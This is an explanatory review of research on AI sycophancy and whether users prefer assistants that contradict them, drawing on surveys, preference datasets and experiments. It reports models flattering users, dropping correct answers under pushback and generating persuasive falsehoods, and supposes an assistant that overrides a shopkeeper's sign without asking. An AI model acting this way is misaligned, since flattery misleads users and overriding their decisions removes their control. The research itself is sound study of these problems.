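# Whether users want AI assistants that contradict them

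## What it means for an assistant to contradict its user, and how preferences are measured

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are programs that answer people in ordinary language. People bring them factual questions, drafts, plans and quarrels, and some of what they say is mistaken. An assistant can then agree, object or take no position, and the companies that build assistants have to decide which of these to encourage. That decision depends partly on what users want, which is hard to establish because people often ask for truthful assistants, but many of them then rate agreeable ones higher.

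For example, a shopkeeper has marked everything down by 20 per cent and will take another 20 per cent off at the till. She asks an assistant for a window sign announcing 40 per cent off. The discount is actually 36 per cent, because a 100-dollar coat falls to 80 dollars and then to 64. The assistant might tell her that 40 is right and write the sign, write the sign without mentioning the error, point out that the discount is 36 per cent, or decline to write a sign that overstates it.

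A *contradiction* is any reply that disputes the user's claim, judgement or plan, including corrections and criticism. A *refusal* is a reply that declines, wholly or partly, to do what the user asked. The assistant can contradict the shopkeeper without refusing, by correcting her sum and still writing her sign, or refuse to write the sign without disputing the sum. *Stance* is whether the reply agrees with the user's view, disagrees with it or stays neutral. *Tone* is how warm, complimentary or gentle the reply is. "Good idea for a sale, though two cuts of 20 come to 36" and "Wrong, it's 36" take the same stance in different tones. If an experiment compares a friendly assistant that agrees with a curt one that disagrees, we can't tell whether the disagreement or the curtness put people off.

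*Sycophancy* means agreeing with, praising or validating the user when the facts or an independent judgement do not warrant it. If the shopkeeper had planned a single cut of 40 per cent, "yes, that's 40 per cent off" would be correct, not sycophantic. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) builds this distinction into its grading system, which first labels the user's claim (valid, invalid, contested and so on) and then places the reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. A failure to challenge counts against the model only if the claim called for correction.

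*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) uses a narrower definition for questions with a known answer. Sycophantic agreement occurs when the model gives the user's incorrect claim as its answer. The analysis covers only cases where the model answers correctly when the question is worded neutrally, so it excludes ordinary mistakes that the model would have made anyway.

### One word for several behaviours

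Many conversations have no *y\**. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) quote a user who asks whether it was wrong to pretend to a girlfriend of two years to be broke and unemployed. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, answered that the user was not at fault and that the pretence seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship. To detect such replies, Cheng and colleagues borrow the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "face", the self-image a person wants others to uphold, and define social sycophancy as preserving the user's face too much. They look for emotional validation, vague guidance when clear guidance is called for, acceptance of the user's framing, and support for the user's conduct in a moral conflict.

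Cheng and colleagues tested that last behaviour using disputes that online readers had settled in one party's favour. They had a model rewrite each dispute from the other party's side, then gave both versions to 11 models. In 48 per cent of cases, on average, the models cleared whichever party was asking.

*Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) points out that social sycophancy can occur without any change in the model's underlying judgement; a reply can flatter the shopkeeper and still get the discount right. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) sorts cases by what the model aligns with, how it does so and how much harm follows, while *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) develops a questionnaire, starting from researchers' descriptions and dictionary entries. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) object to the word "sycophancy" where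 no people take part in the measuring, since a sycophant wants someone's favour. None of the automated tests they reviewed measured whether recipients perceived flattery, and they prefer to call what those tests detect "agreeableness bias".

*What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest attempt to classify sycophantic behaviours. It reviews 70 papers and sorts the behaviours by whether the reply caters to the user's position or to the user as a person, and by whether it does so openly or through framing, omission and tone. Finer divisions bring the total to eight categories, and the shopkeeper's assistant could fall into any of them. The numbers are Ye and colleagues' counts of papers on each category, and one paper can count towards several.

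| What the reply caters to | Openly | By framing, omission or tone |
|---|---|---|
| A claim one can check | Confirms that the discount is 40 per cent (44 papers) | Writes the sign and passes over the sum (11) |
| An opinion or preference | Agrees that sales are the only way to win customers (30) | Lists only the arguments for holding a sale (16) |
| Ability or character | Calls her a born marketer (12) | Holds her draft to a lower standard (1) |
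| Feelings | Endorses her anger at a customer, deserved or not (11) | Leaves out a criticism that might sting (5) |

Ye and colleagues then asked 106 researchers, 47 of whom had written papers in the review, to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Dropping a correct answer after the user pushes back received the highest rating, 2.13. Unwarranted praise scored 1.74, leaving out feedback that might hurt the user's feelings scored 0.39, and mirroring the user's way of writing scored just below zero. Behaviours that catered to the user's position received similar average ratings whether they did so openly (1.13) or indirectly (1.20), but those that catered to the user personally averaged 1.15 when open and 0.14 when indirect.

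The experts agreed far less with each other than those averages suggest. The reliability of a single expert's ratings was 0.18, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The reliability of the group average was 0.96, but averaging over 106 people produces a high figure for almost any ratings that have something in common. Some of the disagreement may also come from the rating scale. Five respondents told Ye and colleagues afterwards that they had been unsure what its negative half meant, and the contrast between open and indirect catering was no longer statistically significant when the researchers counted negative ratings as zero. Still, 94 per cent of the experts agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem, even though they agreed less on what counts as sycophancy.

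Ye and colleagues note that Google's Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic model in SycEval, which tests whether models give way to factual rebuttals, but as the least sycophantic on *ELEPHANT*'s social measures. Both rankings can be right because the tests measure different behaviour. If a study finds that users like praise, we therefore learn little about whether they like being told that a wrong sum is correct.

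### Two meanings of autonomy

"Autonomy" is similarly confusing, because writers use it to describe both users and machines. *User autonomy* is the user's freedom to form a view and decide without steering, lectures or overruling. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* refers to this kind of autonomy when it lists respect for user freedom among the aims of the company's rules for model behaviour. *Assistant independence* is the assistant's readiness to hold its own judgement, to object, or to act without instruction. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) focuses on acting, and defines autonomy as how far a developer designs an agent to operate without user involvement.

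Suppose the shopkeeper's assistant can send files to her printer. It notices the error, changes the sign to 36 per cent and prints it. The new figure is correct, but the assistant has made her decision for her. She might have preferred to take 25 per cent off at the till, which would have made the original sign true. She can still choose not to use the new sign, but *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) argues that, in delegated work generally, keeping the final say over whether to use something an AI has made does not by itself give a person control over what it does. An assistant that told her the correct figure and waited would have shown just as much independence and left the decision to her.

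Flattery can damage user autonomy too. A Californian bill on companion chatbots, which Ye and colleagues discuss, defines "excessively sycophantic" behaviour as behaviour likely to "subvert or impair the user's autonomy, decision making, or choice". On that view, the shopkeeper is less free if the assistant tells her that 40 per cent is right, because she then decides on a false figure. Someone else might say that the lecture on misleading advertising limits her freedom. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a set of tests for whether assistants support human agency, calls the notion contested.

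Psychologists use the word *reactance* for the irritation and resistance people feel when they think someone is threatening their freedom to decide. Reactance makes any complaint about an assistant harder to interpret. A user who gives a correction a low rating may dislike hearing that she is wrong, or she may accept the correction but resent the assistant for seeming to take over.

### Five ways to find out what users want

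Three-quarters of the experts surveyed by Ye and colleagues agreed that users prefer sycophantic responses. Their opinion is well informed, but testing it requires asking users or observing them.

A *stated preference* is what people say they want from an assistant when asked in general terms, with no particular reply in front of them. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) reports that truthfulness is among the traits people mention most often, but that they may prefer something else in use. A survey can show which qualities people endorse and would defend in public, but it is poor at showing what they would give up for them. Respondents give up nothing by asking for truth in a questionnaire, and they may well be picturing an assistant that corrects other people.

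The alternative is to infer a *revealed preference* from ratings, choices and continued use. Ratings after a chat are the easiest of these to collect. In the experiment behind *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), participants scored how useful and how enjoyable they had found the conversation. Such scores have an advantage over a survey because they concern a reply the person has actually received. But a score combines the rater's reactions to stance, tone, length and everything else about the reply, and it depends on what the rater knows. The shopkeeper who gives top marks to "yes, 40 per cent" may enjoy agreement or may think the answer is correct, and her rating would be the same in both cases.

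Asking people to choose among assistants makes them weigh one against another. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people chatted with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, then chose the one they would most like to keep talking to. A little over half chose the sycophantic one. A choice is better evidence of preference when it has consequences, and *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* gave some participants the chatbot they had asked for in a later task.

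Measured preferences also depend on which assistants an experiment compares. Several experiments use a *default assistant*, a model without added instructions about agreeing or disagreeing, as their point of comparison, and this assistant may already flatter people a good deal. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* found that participants, if anything, slightly disliked a more sycophantic chatbot, but concluded only that people did not want more sycophancy than the default assistant supplied.

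Continued use is harder to fake because it takes up people's time over weeks or months, but many studies only ask people whether they would continue. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people rated themselves 13 per cent more likely to return to a sycophantic model for similar questions, though they may not act on that intention. Records of real use don't show why people stay with a product, which may be because of its price, its memory of past conversations or the lack of anything better. Total use can also hide the fact that people have stopped using AI for some purposes. Some of the users in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) had noticed the flattery and stopped taking emotional matters to AI, while others used it only for practical tasks. One user said, "Out of loneliness, you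 begin accepting it", but would look like a satisfied customer in a usage log.

None of these measures distinguishes users who want agreement from users who mistakenly believe the agreeing assistant is right. To do that, researchers need to measure *considered preferences*, meaning what people want once they know the correct answer or have seen the consequences. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 200 people shop through a chatbot for a product that had to meet some requirement, such as 8K resolution. Each person decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings and one trained on ratings that took simulated outcomes into account scored about the same at first, with averages of 3.74 and 3.69. In the second round, the first chatbot's average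 fell to 2.65, while the other's barely changed, at 3.71.

The method has limits. It requires someone to establish the truth, which is feasible for a television but usually not for a quarrel between sisters. People who learn that they bought the wrong thing may also blame the adviser for more than the advice. The chatbots in this study misdescribed products rather than endorsing opinions the shoppers already held. The drop shows that people resent false good news once they find out it was false, but not that they would have welcomed a contradiction at the time.

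### How ratings shape an assistant

Developers also use one of these measurements, *preference data*, to train models towards the replies people favour. Preference data are human ratings or comparisons of replies. In the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people see two replies to the same message and pick the better one. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to those picks, so that it gives every reply a score *r*. In its common form, the probability that a rater picks reply A over reply B is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). The developers then adjust the assistant, over many rounds, until it produces replies with higher scores. No step in this procedure checks whether a reply is correct unless the raters do. Suppose they pick the agreeing reply 55 times in 100 when the two are otherwise alike. The agreeing reply then scores about 0.2 higher, and training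 pushes the assistant towards agreement, even though nearly half the picks were for the other reply.

Researchers disagree about how strongly real raters favour agreement. Nearly nine in ten of Ye and colleagues' experts named preference learning as the main cause of sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded three public sets of preference data and found a weak preference for agreement that varied with who did the rating. Crowdworkers comparing replies for Anthropic, the company behind Claude, preferred the more agreeable one 35.5 per cent of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9 per cent. In a set from annotators in five countries, the figures were 15.8 and 14.3 per cent. The preference was often strongest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate, though a model trained on such data could still learn the simpler rule that agreement is rewarded. Developers also train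 on more than ratings. Anthropic says that a written constitution, which describes the values and behaviour it wants from Claude, directly shapes how the model behaves.

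## What people say they want: open answers and opinion surveys

Letting people write an assistant's instructions is a direct way to find out what they want from it. In late 2023, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues asked 1,500 people to do this for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and offered £9 an hour for sessions that averaged 70 minutes. The British and American samples roughly matched census figures for age, ethnicity and gender. For the rest of the world, they ran 33 national studies and set quotas so that no region would dominate. Participants were born in 75 countries and lived in 38, but all of them spoke English and the sample leaned towards white, Western and educated people.

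Each participant imagined giving an AI model core principles to follow in every task. In two to five sentences, they described the traits it should show consistently and anything they did not want to see. On a scale from 0 to 100, they also rated how important qualities such as being factual were to them. Afterwards, 1,396 of them talked with some of 21 models and rated the replies, so researchers can compare what each person asked for with what they later liked.

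Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed the written instructions, which averaged 40 words. One researcher read all 1,500 and sorted their contents using a list of about 50 human values, which the pair adapted from an existing scheme. She recorded whether the person wanted each value, wanted its opposite, or had mixed feelings. A second coder independently sorted a tenth of the answers. The two coders' agreement was 0.49, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They understood some categories, such as kindness, differently, so the counts can separate common wishes from rare ones but can't rank wishes that are similarly common.

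Truthfulness was the most common request, made by 49 per cent of participants, while each of the other values was requested by less than a quarter. The table shows the counts most relevant to contradiction. One answer can be counted in several rows.

| What the answer mentioned | Wanted it | Mixed | Opposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 729 | 0 | 0 |
| Kindness, friendliness or support | 348 | 8 | 6 |
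| Politeness | 331 | 4 | 4 |
| Care in reasoning, including admitting uncertainty | 276 | 0 | 0 |
| A range of viewpoints | 155 | 0 | 1 |
| Guardrails (limits on what the assistant will say or do) | 106 | 18 | 38 |
| Doing as it is told | 82 | 0 | 3 |
| Taking a position or influencing users | 12 | 5 | 265 |
| Making its own decisions or having its own opinions | 4 | 0 | 8 |

None of the categories covers correcting the user, so a wish for contradiction has to be inferred from the others. Only 12 people in 1,500 mentioned assistant independence, meaning an assistant with opinions of its own, and eight of those were against it.

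### What a request for truth implies

Most of the people who asked for truthfulness wrote only that the assistant should be "factual", "accurate" or "correct", and some added that it should stay neutral. Suppose a father tells an assistant that sugar makes his children hyperactive. A factual assistant would have to tell him that controlled trials have generally failed to show this. If he asks whether he is too strict about sweets, a demand for facts offers much less guidance, and the assistant could side with him without saying anything false.

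People who explained what they meant by truth wanted different things. Some asked for reliable sources, expert consensus or peer-reviewed findings, which commits them to being contradicted when the experts disagree with them. Others wanted the assistant to gather all sides of a question and let users form their own opinions. Such an assistant would tell the father about the trials and about other parents' impressions, so he would hear the case against his view, but it would not tell him which to believe.

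Many respondents asked the assistant to admit when it was unsure. One wrote, "If you do not know an answer, don't make one up". This request concerns the assistant's own claims, so an assistant could meet it without ever correcting anyone. A smaller number wanted knowledge even if it was unpopular, or truth even if "it hurts". These answers come closest to asking for contradiction, but the respondents who gave them mostly complained of political correctness, censorship and watered-down answers. They may have expected the assistant to challenge other people's views rather than their own.

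Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale do not count these meanings separately, so we can't tell what share of the 49 per cent had their own mistakes in mind, and I would not assume it was large.

 

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale suggest that the insistence on facts reflects frustration with, or press coverage of, "hallucinations", the plausible falsehoods that language models make up. The timing of the PRISM survey supports this explanation. About 7 per cent of its participants used language models every day, whereas Pew Research Center (2026) found that roughly one in four American adults now use chatbots daily. In 2023 the best-known fault of chatbots was making things up, and someone annoyed by an invented book title can ask for truth without thinking about flattery.

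### Warmth, neutrality and guardrails

Nearly a quarter of participants asked for kindness or support, and 22 per cent for politeness. Most of these requests are about tone, so an assistant could meet them while telling the father he is wrong about sugar. A few participants also wanted the assistant to take a particular stance. One asked it to "validate why I may feel certain ways", and another wanted answers in line with their religious views.

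Participants with a graduate or professional degree were about 11 percentage points more likely to ask for truthfulness and about 9 points less likely to ask for kindness or support. Men were about 12 points less likely than women to ask for kindness or support. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale had no hypotheses in advance and present these differences as leads for later research.

The 265 people coded as opposing an assistant that influences its users had two kinds of complaint. Some disliked bias, whether Western, "woke" or commercial. Others wanted user autonomy, with the assistant told to "leave the decision to the human". Because both complaints share one code, the count doesn't measure how many people wanted respect for their own judgement. It also doesn't show that 18 per cent would object to being corrected. An assistant takes a position whether it endorses or disputes a user's politics,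 and telling the father about the trials still leaves him to decide about the sweets.

Thirty-eight people, or 2.5 per cent of the sample, rejected guardrails, and almost three times as many asked for them. (The paper's text gives 4 per cent for rejections, which matches its counts only if that figure includes the 18 people with mixed feelings.) Those with mixed feelings often wanted to be able to override a restriction after a warning. One participant described their frustration when a model refused to help them rehearse coming out to a transphobic parent.

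These counts probably understate how many people would endorse each value if asked about it directly. Participants wrote down whatever came to mind first, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale point out that people may leave out things they want but already get.

### An international survey that asked about correction

The Collective Intelligence Project, which gathers public views on AI for developers and policymakers, asked about correction more directly. Its *Global Dialogues* programme recruits people through Prolific for sessions of 15 to 60 minutes. By the end of 2025, the programme had held seven rounds with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries, according to the organisation's *How the World Lives with AI*.

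The seventh round was about AI and mental health. One group of 1,033 people answered open questions about public opinion and safeguards, and another of 1,055 completed psychological questionnaires. The Collective Intelligence Project's *How AI is Reshaping Our Realities* calls the combined sample "semi-representative" and reports that 77.4 per cent agreed that AI systems should "provide alternative viewpoints or corrective information when users discuss inaccurate topics".

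That wording is the project's paraphrase of its question, and it asks about corrective information or alternative viewpoints. Corrective information would tell the father that the trials found no effect. An alternative viewpoint might be that some parents blame the excitement of birthday parties, a view he could accept or reject. Someone who wants only alternative viewpoints can still agree with the statement. The phrase "inaccurate topics" also presupposes that the user is wrong, which is usually what a user and an assistant disagree about.

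In the same round, 37 per cent named "validation and understanding" as a main benefit of using AI. This answer is compatible with that of the 77.4 per cent, although the project contrasts the two. A person can reasonably enjoy feeling understood and still want to hear about factual errors, and if the same people answered both questions, at least 14 per cent must have given both answers.

The project also asked people how AI had affected their important beliefs. In response, 44.5 per cent of respondents said it had made them more certain and 4.8 per cent said less certain. For social media, the figures were 38.5 and 13.9 per cent. The project attributes the difference to sycophancy. Flattery could have this effect, but people also become more certain when they look something up and find they were right. The project did not check whether the beliefs were true.

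People who scored higher on a questionnaire about delusional thinking were more likely to use AI to validate beliefs that people around them had dismissed (a correlation of 0.37, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). They were also more likely to feel patronised by the AI's unwavering support (0.39) and suspicious of it (0.365). So seeking validation can go together with distrusting it, and a question about whether people want validation would miss the distrust.

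Survey results also tend to be overstated when others repeat them. Tech and Social Cohesion's *Designed to Agree* says that 77 per cent of people "wish AI did a better job" of offering other viewpoints and corrections, but the project found agreement that assistants should correct people, not complaints that they fail to. Polls by companies with something to sell need even more care. Ham (2025), in *Survey*, reported a Joi AI poll under a headline claiming that 58 per cent of ChatGPT users want the bot to argue back, but those users had said that its excessive politeness feels like customer service.

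### Why general answers may mislead

Few people would write "agree with me" in a list of core principles, even anonymously, and the PRISM question encouraged idealistic answers by asking for principles that should hold in every task. Asking people whether they agree with a statement, as the Collective Intelligence Project did, adds another problem, because some respondents tend to agree with whatever sounds reasonable.

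The project's statement was about what should happen when "users" are inaccurate, so respondents could also have pictured other people being corrected. Answers to the project's questions about mental health crises suggest that this matters. When the person at risk was a friend, 30.1 per cent wanted a human to review the conversation and reach out. When respondents imagined being at risk themselves, they leaned towards less invasive measures, with 38.9 per cent choosing a simple referral to a crisis line and 12.9 per cent saying the company should do nothing. A mental health crisis is very different from a factual mistake, but the answers show that people can want firmer treatment for others than for themselves.

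Abstract wording also makes stated priorities hard to interpret. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) compared the PRISM participants' stated priorities with their ratings of 29,347 replies. They measured each quality in the survey from the text of the reply, for example by counting numbers and capitalised words for "factual and informative". On average, people who gave a quality higher priority did not noticeably favour replies that scored higher on the matching measure. But they did give higher ratings to models that other participants had judged strong on that quality. Their stated priorities were therefore related to their ratings, but described an overall impression that the text measures mostly failed to capture.

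People may find a reply factual for reasons that have little to do with truth. In Chen and colleagues' analysis, longer replies seemed more factual to people, while the density of numbers and names made almost no difference. Length was also more strongly linked to ratings than any other feature they measured, although the survey had never asked about it. Someone who asks for a factual assistant may therefore give higher ratings to a long-winded one.

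Specific requests were a better guide to how people rated answers. Participants who had asked for shorter answers when commenting on earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ratings. Chen and colleagues did not look for requests to be contradicted, but their result suggests that "tell me when my figures are wrong" would be better evidence of what a person wants than "be truthful."

In the same data, people's priorities shifted once they had replies to judge. Before the conversations, participants rated the importance of being factual at 88.7 out of 100 on average, and of reflecting their own values or culture at 54.2. After each conversation, they rated how much the same qualities had mattered in choosing their favourite reply. Being factual fell to 79.4 and reflecting their values rose to 67.0, narrowing the gap from about 34 points to about 12. Part of the change is an artefact,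 because participants could mark a quality as not applicable. In conversations on topics they chose themselves, about a fifth did so for values, which removed many of the people to whom values mattered least from the average.

People who want the truth also may not recognise it. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 randomly chosen PRISM conversations and found 12 replies that made factual claims, nine of which contained at least one error. In two cases the user had preferred the reply with the most mistakes. Another user, who knew a lot about Italian comics, kept testing the model until it made something up. A third asked whether COVID vaccines were safe and dismissed the correct replies as propaganda. These are only a few cases, but that last user could sincerely have asked for a truthful assistant.

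## Whether raters reward agreement or correctness

The PRISM participant who dismissed correct replies about COVID vaccines as propaganda may have disliked being contradicted, or may simply have thought the replies were false. The difference matters because better-informed raters would help if people reward agreement because they mistake it for accuracy, but would help much less if people want agreement even when they know the answer is wrong.

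Research on this question goes back to *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2024), first released in October 2023. They tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found that all of them tended to defer to the user. Claude 1.3, for example, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 per cent of questions when a user doubted its correct answer. Developers had trained all five on human feedback, so Sharma and colleagues then asked whether that feedback favoured agreement.

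### Which features win a rater's vote

They took 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's public preference data, in which crowdworkers had picked the more helpful reply of each pair. GPT-4 then compared the two replies on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite, funnier or closer to the user's beliefs. Each comparison became a number φ, equal to +1 if reply A had more of the feature, −1 if reply B did, and 0 if they tied. A logistic regression used these numbers to predict the crowdworkers' choices:

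probability of picking A = 1/(1 + e^−(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃))

This is the same curve that developers use to fit a reward model, with named features in place of a learned score. Each α measures how much one feature affects the choice when the replies tie on all the others. On pairs not used to fit it, the regression predicted the crowdworkers' pick 71.3 per cent of the time. A large reward model trained on the same data reached about 72 per cent, so the 23 features left out little that could help the larger model predict the picks.

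Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of which reply raters preferred, though an authoritative manner was a stronger one in some versions of the analysis. Raters also favoured truthful replies. No single feature had a large effect. The strongest raised a reply's chance of being preferred by about 6 percentage points, for example from 50 to about 56 per cent.

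The belief-matching result is easy to overinterpret. GPT-4 judged which reply agreed better with the user's "preferences, biases, and beliefs", which include correct beliefs and harmless preferences as well as errors, so giving a vegetarian a vegetarian recipe would count. The regression also controlled for truthfulness only as GPT-4 judged it, whereas the crowdworkers relied on their own beliefs about what was true. A crowdworker who believes that sugar makes children hyperactive will think a reply that agrees with her is the accurate one, and her vote for it will show up in the data as a reward for agreement.

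### Persuasive falsehoods against corrections

To compare agreement with correctness directly, Sharma and colleagues then collected 266 misconceptions, including the one about sugar, and wrote prompts in which a user states a misconception and asks what the assistant thinks. In one prompt, the user believes that the sun looks yellow from space. A sycophantic reply agreed and falsely claimed that NASA's cameras have filters that make it look white. A bare correction said only, "Actually, that doesn't seem right to me." A full correction explained how the atmosphere makes a white sun look yellow from the ground.

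These were unusually good sycophantic replies. For each one, Sharma and colleagues told a model to deceive people, generated 4,096 replies and kept the one that a preference model scored highest.

The preference model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2 scored these replies first. It rated the sycophantic reply above the bare correction 95 per cent of the time. The full correction usually beat the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest of eight groups of misconceptions the sycophantic reply scored higher 45 per cent of the time.

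The 95 per cent figure compares a persuasive paragraph with a single sentence that gives no reasons, so it partly measures how little anyone gains from a bare contradiction. The 45 per cent figure depends on how Sharma and colleagues ranked difficulty. They used the probability Claude 2 assigned to each claim being true, and the preference model may have shared Claude 2's mistakes. Some of the claims are also hard to call false. The appendix to *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* lists all 266, and the hardest group includes the claim that processed and junk food has made human diets worse. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that a few of the claims may be true.

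Human raters saw only the full corrections and the sycophantic replies. Five crowdworkers, instructed not to look anything up, judged each pair, for a total of 1,330 comparisons. They tended to prefer the corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

The sycophantic replies agreed with misconceptions stated by an imaginary user, so the crowdworkers who chose them were not rewarding flattery of themselves. They may have held the same mistaken beliefs, or the arguments may have persuaded them. In either case, the experiment shows that false replies can win votes because people find them convincing. It can't show how the same people would vote if they had made the mistake themselves and knew it was a mistake.

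Sharma and colleagues also found that training on such votes had mixed effects on sycophancy. Using the Claude 2 preference model to pick the best of up to 32 replies made the chosen replies less likely to give the user's wrong answer or repeat the user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But some kinds of sycophancy, including biased feedback on users' work, increased during Claude 2's actual reinforcement learning. When the researchers placed an explicit request for truthful answers before the conversation, the same preference model consistently picked less sycophantic replies. The model could apparently distinguish sycophantic replies from truthful ones, at least some of the time, but by default gave the difference too little weight.

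### What later studies changed

Later work has mostly confirmed that raters tend to prefer agreement, though the tendency now looks smaller and more dependent on the setting. In the most direct check, Bhattacharjee and colleagues also sorted their three sets of preference data by whether the user was right. One was the Anthropic data that Sharma and colleagues had used. Another came from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people put a question to two models and vote for the better reply. The third was Community Alignment, the five-country set built to study differences in values.

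The table shows, in percentage points, the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the more agreeable reply minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

| The user's claim | Anthropic crowdworkers | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual and correct | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Correct, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
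| Factual and contested | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Moral or interpersonal, contested | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Moral or interpersonal, mistaken | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The top two rows are what we would expect if raters care about accuracy, since the agreeable reply was the right one. The bottom row is more troubling for anyone who hopes people welcome correction. Chatbot Arena's voters favoured agreement most strongly when a moral or personal claim was mistaken, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly preferred less agreement in those cases.

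The difference may come from who was voting. Chatbot Arena's voters are real users judging replies to their own messages. Anthropic told its crowdworkers to choose as if they had written the requests, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that Community Alignment's annotators may have been thinking more about questions of value. But the three datasets also contain different questions, and a language model decided which claims were mistaken. Users who describe their own quarrels to a chatbot may believe they were in the right, so even the +23.4 result doesn't establish that they wanted flattery.

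Human raters may not be the main source of the pressure toward sycophancy, because developers increasingly use language models as judges. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), human annotators preferred the more sycophantic reply about 50 per cent of the time, which amounts to no preference, while language-model judges preferred it roughly 75 to 85 per cent of the time.

An automated judge's instructions can also encourage sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model on the scores of judges that followed written criteria. Criteria that emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than paired criteria that suppressed those values. The researchers chose these values because they seemed likely to have this effect, so the result shows that such criteria can encourage sycophancy, but not how often they do.

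Other researchers doubt that most sycophancy begins in preference training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on three open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. Before preference training, a model learns to predict text and then to imitate example answers. By the end of the imitation stage, every model had at least 92 per cent of the sycophancy score it would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

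*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of models from five families. It found that dropping a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from models trained only to predict text, but present in every model with further training. This conflicts with Yang and colleagues, whose text-predicting models gave up correct answers in 59 to 78 per cent of cases, more often than the same models did after training on example answers. Measurements of text-predicting models are fragile because these models continue a text rather than hold a conversation, and Yang and colleagues had to discard many incoherent replies from them. The two studies agree that models trained on example answers have the habit.

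If they are right, developers' choice of example answers deserves more of the blame than it usually gets. It would still be unclear what raters want, because people may reward agreement even in a model that learned to agree from another source.

### Liking agreement and believing it

A simple model shows why ratings alone can't settle the matter. Suppose that someone answers a quiz question, sees an assistant's answer to the same question and gives it stars according to this rule:

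rating = a + b(correct) + c(agrees) + d(correct and agrees)

Each bracket equals 1 if the description fits the assistant's answer and 0 if it doesn't. The coefficients then have these meanings:

- *a* is the rating for an answer that is wrong and disagrees with the rater.
- *b* is what an answer gains by being correct when it disagrees.
- *c* is what an answer gains by agreeing when it is wrong.
- *d* is the further gain or loss when an answer is both correct and agrees.

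If *c* is positive, the rater gives a wrong answer extra stars for agreeing with her, which is a preference for sycophancy in the strict sense. If the answer is correct, agreement adds *c* + *d* stars. A rater with *c* = 0 and a positive *d* rewards agreement only when she is right, so an honest assistant can satisfy her.

This rule assumes that she knows which answers are correct. Usually she doesn't, and has to rate on her best guess. Let *p* be the probability she gives to the assistant being right when it agrees with her, and *q* the probability when it disagrees. On average, her rating for agreement exceeds her rating for disagreement by

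b(p − q) + c + dp

The first term comes from the rater's belief that the answer agreeing with her is more likely to be correct, not from a desire for agreement.

A rater who values only correctness may still give higher ratings when an assistant agrees with her, because she thinks it is more likely to be right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *a* = 1, *b* = 2, and *c* and *d* are zero. If she thinks the assistant is right with probability 0.8 when it agrees with her and 0.4 when it disagrees, she gives 1 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.6 stars for agreement and 1 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.8 for disagreement. A second invented rater, who values only agreement, gives the same ratings if *a* = 1.8, *c* = 0.8, and *b* and *d* are zero. A developer who saw only these ratings could not tell which rater valued correctness, so high ratings for agreement do not prove that raters want flattery.

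Their ratings come apart once they know the answer before they rate.

| What the rater sees | Values only correctness | Values only agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Truth hidden, assistant agrees | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Truth hidden, assistant disagrees | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Truth known, correct and agrees | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| Truth known, correct and disagrees | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Truth known, wrong and agrees | 1.0 | 2.6 |
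| Truth known, wrong and disagrees | 1.0 | 1.8 |

Agreement is often a reasonable sign of accuracy. If two people work out a sum separately and get the same result, it is probably right. This doesn't hold if one copied the other, and a sycophantic assistant does something close to copying. A rater who doesn't realise this will overestimate the chance that the assistant's answer is correct and reward it accordingly. Ordinary users can make the same mistake when they give a thumbs-up, which OpenAI has also used in training.

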